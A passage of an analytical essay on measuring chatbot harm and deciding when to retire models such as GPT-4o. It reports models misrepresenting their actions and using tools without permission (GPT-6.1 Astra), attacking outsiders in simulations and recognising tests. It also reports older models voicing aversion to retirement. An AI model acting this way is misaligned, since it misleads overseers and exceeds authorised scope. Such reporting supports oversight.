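| Total flagged | about 145 | about 122 |

The new model fails half as often as the old one, but its flagged rate is only 16% lower. Flagging distorts the absolute gap between the models much less than the ratio, giving a gap of 22.5 per 100,000 instead of 25.

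If $s$ is the share of undesired responses that the grader catches, $f$ the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, and $a$ the share of all responses that it flags, the true rate is

$$\frac{a - f}{s - f}.$$

This gives (0.00145 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 50 per 100,000, for the old model and about 25 per 100,000 for the new one.

The correction requires a very precise estimate of $f$. A developer who estimated $f$ at 0.12% when it was actually 0.1% would get corrected rates of 28 and 3 per 100,000 and conclude that the new model had cut failures by 90%. People would have to label nearly 400,000 acceptable responses to estimate $f$ to within a tenth of its value. The developer also needs separate estimates of $s$ and $f$ for each model, because differences in style may make one model's responses easier to grade.

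Having people check a sample of the flagged responses takes much less work. In the invented example, they would find that 31% of the old model's flagged responses and 18% of the new one's were undesired. Multiplying these shares by the totals flagged gives about 45 and 22.5, which is the correct 2-to-1 ratio. This works only if the grader misses the same share of both models' failures. Suppose two equally dangerous models each fail 50 times, but the new model's failures are subtler. If the grader catches 90% of the old model's failures and only 60% of the new one's, the models will appear to fail 45 and 30 times. The people checking also have to be right, and even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed with each other.

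OpenAI's graders must be much more accurate than the invented grader. They flagged only 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses for unsafe help with self-harm, so they can't have wrongly flagged more than that. But at such low rates, even two false alarms per 100,000 responses would noticeably change the comparison between models. The measured rate fell by 26% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 5.0 to 3.7. Removing two false alarms from each figure would make the fall 43%, from 3.0 to 1.7.

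### The same grader at the same time

Graders change too, so a new model can look safer than an old one when only the grading has changed. In 2020, researchers used Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores text for toxicity, to score a public collection of about 100,000 prompts. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) scored the same prompts again in February 2023 and reported 49% fewer toxic ones, although their printed counts (21,744 and 11,676) give a fall of 46%. The tool's owner had updated it in between without clearly announcing the changes.

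The tool's changes also affected a public ranking of 37 language models. The organisers had scored each model when they added it and kept the old scores. Although the ranking was only about six months old, 13 models got a different score on the main measure when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved responses. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd because its measured share of toxic responses fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A shift of that size could easily reverse a close comparison between two generations.

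A developer should therefore grade both models' responses in one run, with the same grader version and instructions, rather than take the old model's rate from the document published at its release. OpenAI's graders have changed since it released GPT-5, and Williams and colleagues used recalculated GPT-5 scores to compare it with later models. The developer has to keep a sample of the old model's responses to regrade. If privacy rules require it to delete them, it could keep a frozen copy of the grader and use that on the new model instead. Outsiders who rely on a commercial grader may not be able to keep a frozen copy.

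### Studies of people who came to harm

Even perfect grading would only count undesired responses. To find out whether those responses harm people, researchers have to look at what happened to the users.

A Danish study of psychiatric records is one of the few systematic attempts to find such harm. Researchers searched the notes of 53,974 patients in one region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

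The study does not identify which model generation these patients used. It covers only September 2022 to June 2025, before GPT-5 was released, so it could not have compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The 38 cases also don't give a rate of harm, because clinicians did not systematically ask patients about chatbots. Recorded cases became more common over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who worked on the study, told Healthcare in Europe that part of the increase was probably due to greater awareness among staff. It is also impossible to tell from the notes how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

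A similar study that did record the model would need many more cases. Suppose two models were used equally and 38 patients came to harm, 24 with the old model and 14 with the new one. A split at least that uneven would occur about 14% of the time even if the models were equally dangerous.

Reports on individual patients give more detail, but they rarely show how much the chatbot contributed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

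There appears to be no published study, randomised or not, of whether people who used GPT-4o came to more harm than similar people who used GPT-5.

### What a count of undesired responses can miss

Without such a study, a developer has to guess how dangerous each kind of undesired response is, and the guess can decide which model looks safer. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe responses on self-harm fell by 1.3 per 100,000, while responses that encouraged emotional reliance rose by 19.5 per 100,000. Counting only these two kinds, GPT-5.4 does less harm if an unsafe response on self-harm is more than 15 times as dangerous as one that encourages reliance. That may well be true, but nobody has measured it. The developer can avoid guessing only if one model does better on every kind of response.

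The danger also depends on the person, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's grader rated many more conversations high-risk when it had the users' histories.

Some harm may occur even if a grader would flag none of the responses. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. The graders that Williams and colleagues used each labelled only the last reply in a conversation. Such a grader could find every reply acceptable even if the user talks to the chatbot until four every morning.

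Harm can also take months to appear. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department with delusions and hallucinations. They found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, starting three months earlier, in which the chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever and a racing heart, so there were other possible causes. A ChatGPT user with a similar history who started in June 2025 and went to hospital in September could have spent two months with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5, so it could easily be a mistake to blame the model in use on the day of the emergency.

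A count of undesired responses may also leave out people a model should have helped but didn't. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, none of which covers refusing a reasonable request. OpenAI's October 2025 standards are better in this respect because they also include empathy and support.

Many people may depend on such help. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. In the Danish records, 32 patients had used a chatbot in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, compared with 38 who showed signs of harm.

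A new model could give fewer undesired responses than the old one and still leave more people hurt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives 30 fewer harmful replies but turns away 5,000 more people in distress. If one in ten harmful replies leads to an injury, the new model prevents three injuries. If one in 1,000 of the additional people turned away comes to harm that a good conversation would have prevented, five more people are harmed.

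### Linking responses to injuries

To find out how well grades reflect harm, researchers need people's conversations, the exact model that wrote each reply, and a record of what happened to those people afterwards. A psychiatric service could start collecting these without a developer's help by asking patients for their complete ChatGPT histories and for permission to link the histories to their medical records. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors exported such histories, which identified the models. The clinicians who reported the case of manic psychosis suggest asking patients which models they use. That would be easier, but patients may not know which model answered them, especially if the product routes some messages to a different one.

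A correlation between undesired replies and later injuries would not be enough to show that the replies caused the injuries. Someone who is becoming psychotic will probably write more delusional messages, receive more replies that go along with them, and be more likely to end up in hospital, even if the replies make no difference.

A developer could get around this problem by using the randomness in a chatbot's wording, as Kireyev did to study refusals. Among people who sent almost the same message, the developer could compare how many later needed emergency care after a good reply and after a bad one. If one bad reply raised that risk from 1% to 1.1% (invented figures), the comparison would need about 160,000 people per group. At four unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 messages, the developer would need about 4 billion messages to find that many bad replies. Only a large developer could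 attempt this, and the comparison would still miss harm that builds up over many replies.

The most direct check is to follow people's health in a randomised trial of the two models. If 1% of people assigned to the old model and 0.8% of those assigned to the new one needed emergency psychiatric care within six months (these figures are also invented), the trial would need about 35,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would include harm from refusals and from conversations in which no single reply looked wrong, which a count of undesired responses would miss.

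One trial would show which of those two models was safer, but not whether grades are reliable in general. To find that out, developers would need to repeat the comparison with several pairs of models and see whether the model with better grades usually had fewer emergencies. Medical researchers make similar comparisons across trials before they accept a blood test as a substitute for measuring illness or death.

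## When the evidence is enough to retire a model

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT without publishing a trial, a study of users' health, or a harm rate for GPT-4o or its successors. Whether the evidence was still enough to retire the model depends partly on whether critics must show that an old model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe enough to keep. It also depends on things a harm rate doesn't measure, including what users lose and what they turn to instead.

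### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Within days it brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI later said that some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off it, and preferred its warmth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company would watch how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In October 2025, Altman said that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults (The Decoder, *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*).

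On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the improvements in personality and creative work that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. OpenAI did not mention harm from GPT-4o in the announcement.

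GPT-4o left ChatGPT on the planned date, although business and education customers could use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Outside software could still call the model through the API. In June, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave no end date for that access but promised advance notice. As of early December 2026, API access continues and is due to end on 14 January 2027.

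The Wall Street Journal reported another reason for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of that article, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. This is compatible with the public explanation, but a count of users is enough to show low demand, while showing that the alternatives are safer requires comparing them with GPT-4o. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the API, which fits the reported worry only if most of the harm came from the way people used the model in ChatGPT. That is plausible, since people probably formed most of their attachments there.

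The 0.1% figure is also weak evidence about harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez converts it to about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users, while a calculation from weekly users gives 800,000. Either way, low demand limits the total harm GPT-4o could do and the number of people who would miss it, but it does not show whether those people would be better off without it.

The best public comparison, by OpenAI's clinicians, favoured the October version of GPT-5 over GPT-4o, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate's smaller test of an earlier GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o. Neither test included GPT-5.2, which most users had moved to by January. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o. OpenAI's estimates from real traffic did not cover GPT-4o.

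The Human Line Project, a group that supports victims, had also collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Like the lawsuits, these cases don't give a rate of harm, because they don't include a count of everyone who used the model. The public evidence made it reasonable to suspect that GPT-4o was worse for people in crisis, but it did not show that the model's remaining users would come to less harm on GPT-5.2.

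### Where the old model's users go

Even proof that an older model causes more harm than its successor does not settle whether to retire it, because some users will not move to the successor. Days before the February withdrawal, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some people were building their own versions of GPT-4o through the API. Those versions would keep the model's warmth but probably lose ChatGPT's routing of sensitive messages.

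Suppose an old model has 800,000 users, and each week 40 in every 100,000 of them have a serious event, such as a suicide attempt or an emergency psychiatric admission (these numbers are invented). When the model is retired, 70% of its users move to a successor, where the rate would be 20 per 100,000, and 30% move to another service, where it would be 60.

| Invented example, one week | Users | Events if they stay | Events after they move | Change |
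|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the successor | 560,000 | 224 | 112 | −112 |
| Move to another service | 240,000 | 96 | 144 | +48 |
| All users | 800,000 | 320 | 256 | −64 |

Retirement averts 112 events and adds 48, for a net gain of 64 a week. A developer that compared only the two models would expect to avert 160. In general, if $N$ people use the old model, a share $s_j$ of them move to option $j$, and the rates are $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_j$, the number of events averted per week is

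$$N \sum_j s_j\,(r_{\text{old}} - r_j).$$

The options should include giving up chatbots altogether. To compare people who do that with everyone else, the developer has to count serious events from any cause, since someone who doesn't use a chatbot can still have a crisis.

The number of users changes the size of the effect, but not whether retirement reduces or increases harm. With 100,000 users instead of 800,000, retirement would still avert 8 events a week. The direction of the effect depends on what people switch to, and in this example the gain disappears if half of them choose the other service.

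The result also depends on which users leave. The calculation uses the average risk for them, but the users most attached to the old model may be both the most likely to seek its style elsewhere and the most vulnerable. Suppose the 30% who leave have twice the average risk, or 80 events per 100,000 a week. They then account for 192 of the original 320 weekly events, and the users who move to the successor account for 128. If the successor still halves risk and the other service still raises it by half, retirement averts 64 events a week and adds 96, so it now causes a net increase of 32.

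None of this includes harm from losing the old model. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend, while healthier users might cope well. The Decoder reports that Anina Lampret, a former family therapist attached to a GPT-4o persona, feared the shutdown could lead to suicides. Nobody knows how often this happened. If the loss caused a serious event for one user in 2,000 (another invented figure), that would be 400 events. At a net gain of 64 a week, retirement would take just over six weeks to offset them.

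When a developer retires a model, it can see which users move to the successor, but not what happens to those who close their accounts. To find out, it could survey users before the withdrawal, ask permission to contact them afterwards, and retire the model for a random group first. When OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, it could at least have learned how many of GPT-4o's regular users left ChatGPT in the days before the model returned, though a few days might be too short to show much about what people end up using.

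### Precaution or proof

People who favor withdrawing a model on credible signs of serious harm can argue that proof may never come. A trial that could detect a difference in deaths would need tens of millions of people, and the model would be obsolete by the time it ended. The developer also holds the logs and decides what to measure, so if a model stays in service until critics prove it dangerous, the developer has a reason not to look for harm. A withdrawal, unlike a death, can also be reversed. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it in 2025.

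Signs of harm appear with any model that hundreds of millions of people use. Credible signs are a good reason to investigate urgently and add safeguards, but they justify moving everyone to another model only if there is also some reason to think the other model is better.

A stricter standard would require evidence that the older model does more harm than its successor among the people whom retirement affects. The argument for this standard is that these people lose something definite in exchange for a benefit that nobody has measured. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over GPT-4o's retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Like a lawsuit, his account shows what can happen but not how often, and a newer model might have done as well.

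Users also complained that GPT-5.2 was colder, partly because of guardrails meant to discourage the sort of relationship they had with GPT-4o. This makes the dispute harder to settle with better data. A developer may count an intimate conversation as encouraging emotional reliance, while the user considers it the main benefit of the product. They may agree on how often such conversations happen and still disagree about whether fewer would be better. They should find it easier to agree that suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies are harms, so those outcomes are a better basis for taking a model away against its users' wishes.

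Developers also have financial reasons to retire old models. Without a requirement to show a difference, a company could present a decision about cost as one about safety. But a strict requirement is flawed when only the company has the data. Users should not have to prove that GPT-4o was safe, and injured people should not have to prove that it was worse than GPT-5.2, while OpenAI keeps the conversations that could help answer both questions. It makes more sense to require the developer to run and publish the comparison, whether it wants to retire the model or keep it.

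The two positions differ less than they seem to, because how much certainty a developer needs depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that the old model may be as dangerous as in the invented example, in which case retirement averts 64 events a week, or 1,664 in half a year. Otherwise, it is no worse than any of the alternatives, and retirement averts none. The loss itself causes 400 events either way. If $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, retirement does more good than harm over the half-year when

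$$p \times 1{,}664 > 400,$$

which means when $p$ is above 24%. The developer can therefore be right to retire a model that is probably no worse than the alternatives. But if the loss would cause 1,600 events instead of 400, $p$ has to be above 96%. Much of the dispute over the burden of proof is really about how badly users would take the loss, and there is very little evidence about that.

There is no special reason to use the usual 5% significance level here, because it limits how often false alarms occur without accounting for the harm they do. A quick comparison is still worth waiting for. If a replay takes two weeks, waiting adds at most 128 events in this example, while an unnecessary retirement adds 400.

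### A successor that was less safe

In September 2026, OpenAI showed that it does not assume a newer model is safer. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as a successor to GPT-6 Astra, with large improvements on tasks done without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

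*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope of what people had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes failures that include misrepresenting what the model had or had not done during a task and acting through outside tools and services without asking for permission. A policy of always moving users to the latest generation would have replaced GPT-6 Astra with a model that was better at long tasks but less honest about what it had done during them.

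OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on test results alone, before the model could hurt any customer. That was a reasonable standard because withholding a model disrupts users much less than taking one away. No customer had built a working method or a relationship around GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a similar case because users had had it for only a few days and OpenAI could go back to the previous version. A developer should need less evidence to reverse a recent update than to retire a model that people have relied on for almost two years.

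OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but some problems appear only in use, as the replay forecasts for emotional reliance on GPT-5.4 showed. Keeping the old model available for some months after the successor's release lets the developer compare the two over the same weeks and return to the old model if the successor turns out to be worse.

### Keeping the model with safeguards

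A developer can also keep the old model in service and try to make it less dangerous. The case for this is strong if a small share of users or conversations accounts for most of the harm, because the developer can then act on that share without affecting everyone else. It also keeps people from moving to services with weaker protection.

In the invented example, the old model's users have 320 serious events a week, and retiring the model would avert 64 of them. A safeguard that prevents a fifth of the events on the old model would avert just as many, without the 400 events that losing the model would cause. If it prevents a quarter, it averts 80 a week, more than retirement would. But a safeguard can have the same problem as retirement, since users who find a filter insulting may also go elsewhere.

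OpenAI tried a version of this from August 2025 to February 2026 by limiting GPT-4o to paying users and, from September, routing some sensitive messages to a reasoning model. The subscription requirement reduced the number of people exposed to the model, but it didn't target those most at risk and probably left many of the most attached users with access. OpenAI could have chosen limits that better fit the worry about GPT-4o, such as closing the model to new users, turning off its memory, limiting the length of late-night sessions, or moving users to a newer model for a period after signs of a crisis.

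The main argument against this approach is the reported view inside OpenAI that harm was difficult to contain. One possible explanation is that a router that reacts to signs of acute distress misses a delusion that builds over weeks of friendly conversation. But without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards failed or officials just judged them insufficient. OpenAI could publish the rate of undesired responses to people who selected GPT-4o, before and after routing began. The same figures for GPT-5 users would help separate the effect of routing from that of other changes.

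### What retirement costs besides users' attachment

Anthropic's current policy does not require evidence of harm to retire a model. *Model deprecations* says the company retires older models to make room for new releases, though it also mentions that the replacements are safer and more capable. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. On 23 November 2026, for example, it told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

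Anthropic's retirement timetable can keep a model in service after its successors have done much better in safety tests. Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than Mythos 5.1 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, but Anthropic lists both as active and plans to retire Mythos 5 no sooner than 9 June 2027. This may be defensible, because the newer models may have recognised the tests and safeguards around Mythos 5 could make up for the difference. But it shows that the schedule mainly reflects a model's age and the company's capacity.

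Anthropic lists three downsides of retiring models: users who value a model have to switch, researchers can no longer use it for comparative studies, and retirement poses risks to safety and model welfare. The company has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to eventually make the models publicly available again.

Retiring a model makes its harm harder for outside researchers to study. Once the model is gone, nobody outside the company can rerun a fixed test on it with a better standard, or replay public conversations through both it and a new successor. After GPT-4o leaves the API in January 2027, outsiders will be able to check whether retiring it was a good decision only by using saved responses. A developer could avoid most of this loss by giving approved researchers access to the retired model, without exposing ordinary users to it.

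Anima Labs, a research group founded by two people who write as Janus and Antra Tessera, opposes retirement more broadly. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on the group's behalf but not reviewed by its founders, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that retiring models disrespects them. Starlight cites conversations in which models, especially older Claude models, express strong aversion to their retirement. Newer models express much less aversion. Starlight suspects that this reflects an unhealthy adaptation to how developers treat them, and argues that it is also bad for the alignment of future systems.

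These conversations are weak evidence about what the models want, if they want anything. A model learns to write about its own ending from human texts about death and from whatever its developer trains it to express. The change between generations could come from training alone, with no difference in anything that matters morally. Even someone who gives models' interests some weight could think that several avoidable suicide attempts a week matter more.

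In *On Deprecations*, the founders' own paper, Tessera and Janus (2025) make an objection that depends less on what models feel, which is that retirement is at least partly irreversible and closes off options while uncertainty is high. They accept that developers may keep the weights, but point out that restoring a model does not restore the relationships and working habits people built around it. They also argue that for the most dangerous kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, a more capable new model is the greater threat. These arguments do not address GPT-4o's effect on lonely or delusional users, but they are good reasons to prefer the most reversible action that would deal with the harm, to keep the weights in every case, and to compare the models on more than one kind of harm.

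### Withdrawal in medicine and law

A warning sign can go unresolved for years without the right comparison, as happened with the painkiller rofecoxib. In 2000, the VIGOR trial found that rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers than naproxen, but that more people taking it had heart attacks, 0.4% against 0.1%. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show whether rofecoxib damaged the heart or naproxen protected it. Merck, the manufacturer, favoured the second explanation. The drug stayed on sale, and US regulators added the heart findings to its label in 2002.

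A later trial, APPROVe, gave 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps either rofecoxib or a placebo. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious clotting event (1.50 per 100 people per year), compared with 26 on the placebo (0.78 per 100). Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, soon after the safety board recommended stopping the trial.

A trial of two chatbots would need about as many events as the 72 in APPROVe to have a good chance of detecting a halving of harm. But the difference between APPROVe's groups became apparent only after about 18 months, and few chatbot models stay in wide use much longer than that. A developer that insisted on equally strong evidence would usually get it too late to use. Leaving a product unchanged until the proof is complete can also put many people at risk, as it did when millions took rofecoxib in the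 four years between the two trials.

Clear evidence that rofecoxib caused harm did not settle whether it should stay off the market. In February 2005, a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return with restrictions, though Merck never brought it back. A comparison with a placebo shows that a drug is dangerous, but patients who lose it take something else for their pain, and some of the alternatives to rofecoxib had heart risks too. A chatbot developer faces the same choice the panel did, between removing a product and limiting who can use it.

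AI law provides for withdrawing a model, although it has no equivalent of a drug regulator's routine review of products on sale. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Systemic risks include serious effects on public health. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply. However, providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's obligations, and by then GPT-4o will no longer be available through the API.

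Since January 2026, California law has prohibited operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol to stop it from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Whether this covers a general chatbot such as ChatGPT depends on how courts read the law's definition of a companion chatbot.

The California law requires a safeguard, and the European law concerns the risk from a model in its own right. Neither requires showing that a model is more dangerous than its successor, so a regulator could have grounds to act against both models or neither. A developer that meets the legal minimum still has to decide whether its users would be better off on the newer model.

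### Matching the action to the evidence

A developer can warn users about a model or suspend it instead of retiring it. A warning needs little evidence because it causes users little inconvenience and the developer can remove it the next day. Retirement needs much more evidence because it affects every user of the model, including those it helps. If a model suddenly begins to cause severe harm, the developer should suspend it at once and compare it with its successor afterwards.

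By this standard, the public evidence about GPT-4o in February 2026 justified warnings, tighter limits and the routing that OpenAI had already introduced. It did not show that retiring the model would reduce harm, although OpenAI's private data may have. The company was entitled to stop offering a little-used product for commercial reasons. But a developer that tells users it is removing a model for their safety should publish the comparison behind that claim and its best estimate of where those users will go.

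| Action | Evidence that justifies it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users of the old model | Several well-documented cases of serious harm, even without a denominator | Replay similar conversations through both models |
| Restrict the model, for example by closing it to new users or limiting long sessions | Signs that harm is concentrated in one group or pattern of use | Check whether harm falls, and whether the people affected move to riskier services |
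| Reroute certain subjects to the successor | Better responses from the successor on those subjects, in replay or in difficult tests under more than one reasonable standard | Grade all replies to people who selected the old model, whichever model wrote them |
| Retire the model | More harm among the old model's own users than they would have on the successor, according to a trial or to replay and adjusted counts that agree; safeguards that have not closed the gap; and a net gain after allowing for where users go and for the loss itself | Give notice, keep the weights, and follow former users for months |
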